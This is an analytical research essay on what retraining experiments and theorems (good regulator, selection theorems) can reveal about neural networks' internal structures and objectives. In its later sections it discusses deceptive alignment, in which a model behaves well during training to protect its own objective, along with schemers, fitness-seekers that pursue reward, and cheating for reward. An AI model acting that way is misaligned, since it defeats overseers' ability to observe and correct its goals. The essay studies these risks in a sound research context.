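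A researcher must also decide what counts as the same structure. Tigges and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that a model's high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons involved kept changing. A researcher who checked only whether neuron 347 of layer 8 still had the same function would usually conclude that the structure had vanished, even if another neuron now performed that function.

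| What happens after the change | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| The structure still forms | The changed factor isn't necessary for it, but may still contribute |
| The structure moves and performance holds | The changed factor decided its location |
| The structure disappears and performance holds | The task doesn't require the structure, and the changed factor helped to produce it |
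| The structure disappears and performance drops | The network needed the structure, or the change did harm in some other way |

The last outcome is the hardest to interpret, and it needs a control. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) included one in its study of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Induction heads appear suddenly in training, just as language models get better at learning from examples in their prompt, so some researchers had proposed that the heads underlie much of that ability.

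Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying. Whenever a pair of tokens recurred in the text, they left its second token out of the loss, which excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens. In a model with a billion weights, the number of heads that strongly matched earlier text fell from 12 to one, and accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by two thirds.

They then tested 34 tasks in which copying doesn't help, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1 percent. So learning from examples doesn't require the sudden appearance of induction heads, at least for simple tasks in a model of this size.

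In the control model, the same number of tokens was left out at random. After 5,000 steps it repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the model trained without the reward for copying. This shows that the drop in accuracy came from which tokens were left out, not from having fewer of them.

### What removal costs

| Factor changed | Structure affected | Cost | Who tested it |
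|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Location of massive activations | None: they form in other coordinates | McClendon and colleagues |
| Optimizer (SGD for Adam) | Outlier coordinates, removed in a model with 12 million weights | Same loss, but about 16 times as many steps | Caples and Neuhaus |
| Architecture (normalization) | Massive activations, largest value cut from 3,818 to 92 | None: perplexity 10.0 instead of 10.1 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
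| Architecture (a gate on each head) | Attention sinks, cut from 46 to 6.4 percent of heads | None: perplexity 10.1 for both | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Architecture (more neurons) | Neurons that two features share by chance, made rarer in toy networks | A wider layer | Lecomte and colleagues |
| Positions counted in the loss (long contexts only) | Attention sinks, cut from 46 to 5.8 percent | Perplexity 10.0 instead of 10.1, but the largest activation grew eightfold | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
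| Positions counted in the loss (no repeated pairs) | Most induction heads | Poor copying, but tasks without copying held up | Şahin and colleagues |
| Loss penalty | Class-selective neurons in early and middle layers | Lower accuracy if the penalty starts at once, little change if it starts after five passes through the data | Ranadive and colleagues |
| Loss penalty | Syntactic attention | Loss 1.76 instead of 1.55, grammar 62 instead of 75 percent | Chen and colleagues |

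The rows for outlier coordinates, massive activations and attention sinks are consistent with other evidence that predicting text does not require them. Syntactic attention and induction heads are different because they reflect regularities in the text, where words depend on one another and phrases recur. A model without them loses some ability. Even if removing a structure did not hurt performance, the table cannot show that it had no function. For example, a head with a gate doesn't need a sink because the gate performs the same function.

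### Where retraining misleads

A penalty can suppress more than its target. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, like "ugly" and "nests", so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. BERT did attend less to nearby words under the penalty. Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty may have acted on something closely associated with syntactic attention, though they note that grammar improved only after the syntactic heads appeared, even when they shifted the timing. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated would help separate the effect of suppressing syntactic attention from that of suppressing attention to nearby words.

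Suppression can also be incomplete. Some heads in Şahin and colleagues' altered model still matched earlier text, although the loss no longer rewarded copying. To find out why, they took the output of an early layer that records the previous token in a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that gained most were among those that matched most strongly at the end of ordinary training. The random starting weights therefore seem to give certain heads a slight tendency to match before any training. When Şahin and colleagues also left out repeats of similar tokens, copying fell further, but this removed 52.5 percent of the tokens and lowered the standard scores on the other tasks.

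The network may also find a substitute, which makes the structure look less useful than it was. BERT trained with the penalty throughout scored 0.69 on a set of language-understanding tasks after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary model. After 300,000 steps the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. The penalized model had almost caught up on these tasks by some other means, although its grammatical ability had not recovered.

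Losses that don't match are harder to deal with, since a model may lack a structure simply because it has learned less. Caples and Neuhaus matched the losses only by training the SGD model for far longer than the Adam one. Sometimes the losses cannot be matched. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model had a loss of 2.67 after 5,000 steps and the altered one 3.76, mostly because the test text contained many repeats, which the altered model had never been rewarded for predicting. On tokens that copying cannot predict, the altered model had the lower loss, which the overall figure does not show.

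Retraining a small model may also give a different result from retraining a large one. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that image classifiers improve when training prevents class-selective neurons from developing. Biderman and colleagues credit this finding to Leavitt and Morcos, whose largest network was ResNet18, trained on a reduced set of photographs. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to the larger ResNet-50 with the full ImageNet collection, suppressing the neurons from the start lowered accuracy. The dataset also changed, so network size may not explain the difference, but the improvement does not hold for image classifiers in general. Similarly, replacing Adam was enough to remove the outliers from a model with 12 million weights, but larger models needed other changes as well.

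The largest models are the hardest to test, because few people can afford to train one twice. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that developers rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer. Researchers can instead repeat a test at several smaller sizes and look for a trend. Şahin and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their test on a model with 2.8 billion weights.

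Another option is to resume training from a saved checkpoint with one setting changed, which takes much less compute than a full run. McClendon and colleagues did this with their 51-million-weight model, starting near the point where its activations were largest. Without weight decay, the typical activation kept growing. With weight decay, it shrank by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate fell as usual. The massive activation, however, levelled off at a constant learning rate. A resumed run can show what sustains or shrinks a structure after the checkpoint. If the structure had already formed by then, finding out why it formed requires an earlier checkpoint or a new run.

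## What does a network's internal structure reveal about its objective?

Retraining can show what a structure depends on. Many people who look inside networks also want to know what training shaped a network to do, or what objective it now has.

Work on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, illustrates how people usually infer a network's objective from its structure. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the rules. Some of its channels, which are grids of activity over the board, represent moves that the network will make many steps later. The network extends these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes paths that run into obstacles. One might conclude that training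 favoured planning because planning solves puzzles, and that the network therefore aims to get boxes onto targets.

Every step of that reasoning is plausible for Sokoban, but the same reasoning about outlier coordinates would lead someone to look for a purpose in what is largely a side effect of the Adam optimizer.

### Loss, function and goal

In this kind of reasoning, it is easy to confuse the loss, the function and the goal. The function is what the network outputs for every possible input, including inputs that never occurred in training. A goal, if the network has one, is an outcome that the network represents internally and selects its outputs to bring about.

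A network's loss does not determine the function it learns. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a classifier that learns "white means dog" because the rule happens to work on its training pictures. The loss measured how well it told cats from dogs, but the network learned to detect colour. Cortesi and colleagues found in their volatility forecasts that functions can also differ at nearly equal loss without such a flaw in the data.

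Correct outputs on the training data do not determine a network's goal either. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself optimizes, for instance by searching for a good plan. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that its objective only has to agree with the loss on the training data. Humans are the usual example, since evolution selected them for leaving offspring but they act out of pleasure, love and curiosity. A model that had its own objective and understood that it was in training could even behave as its developers wished so that training would not change that objective. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The model's behaviour in training would then not reveal its goal, which is the main reason for trying to read the goal from its internals.

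### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success at a task forces a system to have a certain internal structure is older than modern neural networks. Conant and Ashby studied regulators, systems that keep some outcome steady, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They called a regulator optimal if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

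Suppose a regulator always keeps a room at 20 degrees by heating it in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and cooling it in hot weather. The entropy of the room's temperature is zero, so the regulator is optimal. It would still be optimal if it had two identical cooling units and tossed a coin on hot days to choose between them, because the room would still always be at 20 degrees.

Conant and Ashby proved that all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state of the system must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability toward the action with the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes. The regulator can therefore use a single action for each state and remain optimal. The simplest optimal regulator is then a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, such as heating when it is cold, doing nothing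 when it is mild, and cooling when it is hot, and this rule is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

So the theorem does not cover the regulator with the coin. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful, and called them "unnecessarily complex". Their proof is about the simplest optimal regulator and does not show that a search process would find it. The model also does not identify the target, because a regulator that always kept the room at 30 degrees would have the same zero entropy and would also be a model of the weather.

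In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth called the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. In the proof, the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, and a regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model. The proof shows that the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first works out the state and then acts on it, though it need not work out the state internally.

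Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must model the system it regulates. The regulator has to make optimal decisions using information stored from an early observation and a later one, and it has to store as little as possible. The later observation also has to be able to present the regulator with many different decision problems. For example, a regulator might read a barometer in the morning and bet on rain in the afternoon. If the bet is always at even odds, it only has to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If it learns the odds only in the afternoon, it has to remember the probability itself. Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the correct probabilities for the state of the system. But a large network has the capacity to store more than the minimum, and nothing in ordinary training forces it to store less.

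Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim that every successful regulator has a model, but changed what counts as a model. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. The beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. The observer also decides what counts as success, and another observer might attribute different beliefs and aims to the same machine. On this account, whether a system has a model depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it.

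### Selection theorems

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme built on results of this type. A selection theorem describes what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour in a broad class of environments. The theorem can also describe only what the best agents have in common, without mentioning selection.

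The coherence theorems are one of his examples. They show that any strategy which no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The equivalence concerns behaviour, so a long table listing the right action for each situation would satisfy it without containing any utilities or probabilities.

More recent theorems reach further into the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone can extract a predictive model of the environment from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. One offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as getting a certain result at most k times in 100 attempts or getting it more than k times. If the true chance is 70 percent, a competent agent changes its choice when k passes about 70, so the switch reveals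 the probability. For a chance P, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall below the best possible. An agent that achieves half the best possible rate on goals of up to 101 steps must encode a 50 percent chance to within 0.1. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. For agents that pursue only immediate results, Richens and colleagues proved that the same approach recovers nothing.

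Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and do well on average instead of on every goal. Suppose two situations look identical now but have different histories, so that a bet succeeds 90 percent of the time in one and 10 percent in the other. An agent whose memory merges them must bet the same way in both, so it averages 50 percent wins across the two instead of the 90 percent it could get by telling them apart. To do well on average, the agent therefore has to remember the difference. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Two highly successful agents are guaranteed to have equivalent memories only if neither stores more distinctions than it needs.

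These theorems establish what a successful system must contain, but not what else it contains. A network could satisfy all of them and still have attention sinks, polysemantic neurons and values in the thousands. They also require much the same things of systems with very different aims. Richens and colleagues describe their procedure as working out an agent's world model from its behaviour and its goal, so the goal has to be known at the start.

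In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022), Wentworth nevertheless hoped to use such theorems to work backward from a structure in one network to the features of the environment that selected for it, and then forward to find the same structure in other networks. He accepted that the necessary theorems did not yet exist, and that a structure that fails to recur might be an accident of one network.

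In a review of Wentworth's post, the user DragonGod gave the backward kind of theorem a separate name, "artifact theorems". These would start from a finished object and identify the objective that produced it. DragonGod proposed to ignore everything about the search process except its objective and power. This would be harmless if every problem had one best solution, as in the convex problems on which much of optimization theory is built. Pascanu and colleagues think such problems have misled researchers into treating optimizers as differing only in speed. A theorem that left out the optimizer could not explain why the sign method found equal weights in the two-weight regression.

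### How much one finding can show

How far a structure supports a hypothesis about the objective depends on how often the structure would appear if the hypothesis were false. Let N be the hypothesis that the network's objective needs the structure S. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(N \mid S)}{P(\text{not } N \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid N)}{P(S \mid \text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)}$$

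Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first, and that the structure appears in 95 percent of networks whose objective needs it. The result then depends on how often the structure appears in networks whose objective doesn't need it.

| Share of networks with the structure when the objective doesn't need it | Probability that the objective needs it, if the structure is present | The same, if the structure is absent |
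|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 51 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 66 percent | 9 percent |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 5 percent |

With 90 percent in the comparison group, finding the structure is almost worthless, while failing to find it is at least moderately informative.

A selection theorem helps with only one of the two rates, how often networks with the objective have the structure. If someone proved that they all must have it, that rate would rise from 95 to 100 percent, and the probability in the top row would rise from 51 to 53 percent. The absence of the structure would then rule the objective out. For example, Ran-Milo's theorem shows that a one-layer softmax model needs an attention sink to solve his trigger task almost perfectly, but a model with a sink may not be solving that task. Estimating the other rate, how often networks without the objective have the structure, requires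 retraining and null models such as randomized networks.

The starting odds also matter. If only one in a hundred objectives on a researcher's list needs the structure, even with the favourable rates of 95 and 5 percent, finding the structure raises the probability that the network has that objective to only 16 percent.

These figures are illustrations. For most structures in large networks, nobody has measured either rate.

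### From structure to goal

The argument from a structure to what a network pursues needs four premises:

1. The network contains the structure.
2. The structure formed because it lowered the loss.
3. Few other objectives would have produced it.
4. The network now pursues what training favoured.

The Sokoban study is good evidence that the structure is present. Taufeeque and colleagues read the network's plans from individual channels and found similar channels in four other networks trained from different seeds. When they edited the movement channels to call for a different move, the network made that move 88.1 percent of the time.

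The plans can control behaviour whether or not they formed because they lowered the loss. Clearing the stored state of the 59 path channels cut the network's success rate by 57.6 percent, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Even clearing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3 percent. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend the plans by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. None of these results depends on why the channels formed, so relying on them means predicting behaviour from a mechanism, not inferring the objective behind a structure.

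A better reply is that a structure which recurs across architectures and optimizers is unlikely to be a side effect of any one of them. Repeated runs of the same setup are weaker evidence. In the table's top row, the structure appears in 95 percent of networks whose objective needs it and 90 percent of those whose objective doesn't. At those rates, finding it in ten independent runs instead of one raises the probability that the objective needs it only from 51 to 63 percent. But suppose the 90 percent rate is due to Adam, and networks trained with SGD have the structure only 10 percent of the time unless their objective needs it. Then finding it in a single SGD run raises the probability from one half to 90 percent. The four extra Sokoban seeds make luck an unlikely explanation for the path channels, but they don't show what the architecture and training method contributed.

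The same calculation can account for the optimizer's effects, so they don't make the inference hopeless. A researcher who knows what Adam tends to produce can include that knowledge in the comparison rate. Outlier coordinates are expected in a model trained with Adam and carry almost no information about its objective, whereas the same outliers in a model trained with SGD would need an explanation. This correction is limited by what researchers know about the optimizer, and most of the evidence about outliers comes from small models.

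Even a structure that certainly helped may be useful for many objectives. A Sokoban network that had to keep every box off the targets would also need to know how boxes move, and would probably plan. Where its plans ended would be better evidence of its objective than the fact that it planned. Taufeeque and colleagues' network extends paths backward from the targets, which fits the intended objective. It also fits any aim that coincided with putting boxes on targets in every training level. The fourth premise concerns whether the network has such an aim.

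### Does training favour goal-directed internals?

Some researchers expect training to produce networks that search for ways to reach a goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates a 2019 argument that training on diverse tasks with limited resources favours compact algorithms, and that a search procedure is more compact than a separate answer for every situation. There are far too many possible Sokoban levels for a network to store a solution to each, but it can store a method for finding one. The path channels show that ordinary trial-and-error training can produce planning without anyone designing it in. Sokoban is a favourable case, though, because it rewards long plans more than most tasks do.

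Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that it is natural to expect such a network to aim at reward, because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no extra reasoning about why good behaviour is useful. It adds that the same two properties make a wider family of similar goals plausible.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that a pattern of computation gains influence in training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three different types of motivation can do equally well by this standard. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or something close to it such as keeping its influence after deployment. A schemer has some unrelated long-term aim and behaves well in training because it needs to reach deployment. A kludge is a collection of narrower drives and habits that together earn as much reward as possible.

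Since behaviour in training cannot separate the three, the prediction depends on the training process's other biases. Simplicity may favour the general motivations, because one aim covers every situation. Counting may favour schemers over fitness-seekers, because many different long-term aims would lead to scheming. Speed may favour kludges, because a habit takes less computation than reasoning about consequences. The main argument against kludges in the model is that they do badly in unfamiliar environments, where training would strengthen whichever general motivation already pointed to the right action. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, though, one narrow drive for each may be enough. Exploration also matters, since many current models probably never learn certain ways of cheating for reward because they don't try them during training.

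The same post defines a motivation as a way of describing inputs and outputs that helps predict decisions. It does not claim that the network contains anything resembling a motivation, so a researcher could correctly predict that training favours reward-seeking and still not know what to look for in the weights.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that there is one internal structure to look for. Two systems may head for cheese in radically different ways, and a single system may contain several algorithms for doing so. The paper tested probing classifiers, which are small models trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity, and neither linear nor non-linear ones could learn to recognise goal-directedness. A mouse can also head for cheese without a complete representation of it, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. Other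 probes might still succeed, and the Sokoban plans show that some of what a network is heading for can be read from its internal activity. DragonGod also questioned whether the picture of an agent with goals fits a language model that has only learned to predict text.

Neither side has measured how often training produces goal-directed internals. The arguments from simplicity, counting and speed support different conclusions, and nobody knows how strongly each of these factors affects a large model. There is good reason to expect some planning where tasks are varied and require many steps, as the theorems of Richens and colleagues and the Sokoban network both suggest. That planning is much weaker evidence for a particular goal, because fitness-seekers and schemers would both plan.

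This matters for safety because, as *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment. The follow-up also notes that the original model left out an important factor, the effect of a system's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations. If reflection can change those motivations after training, even an accurate reading of the finished network could go out of date.
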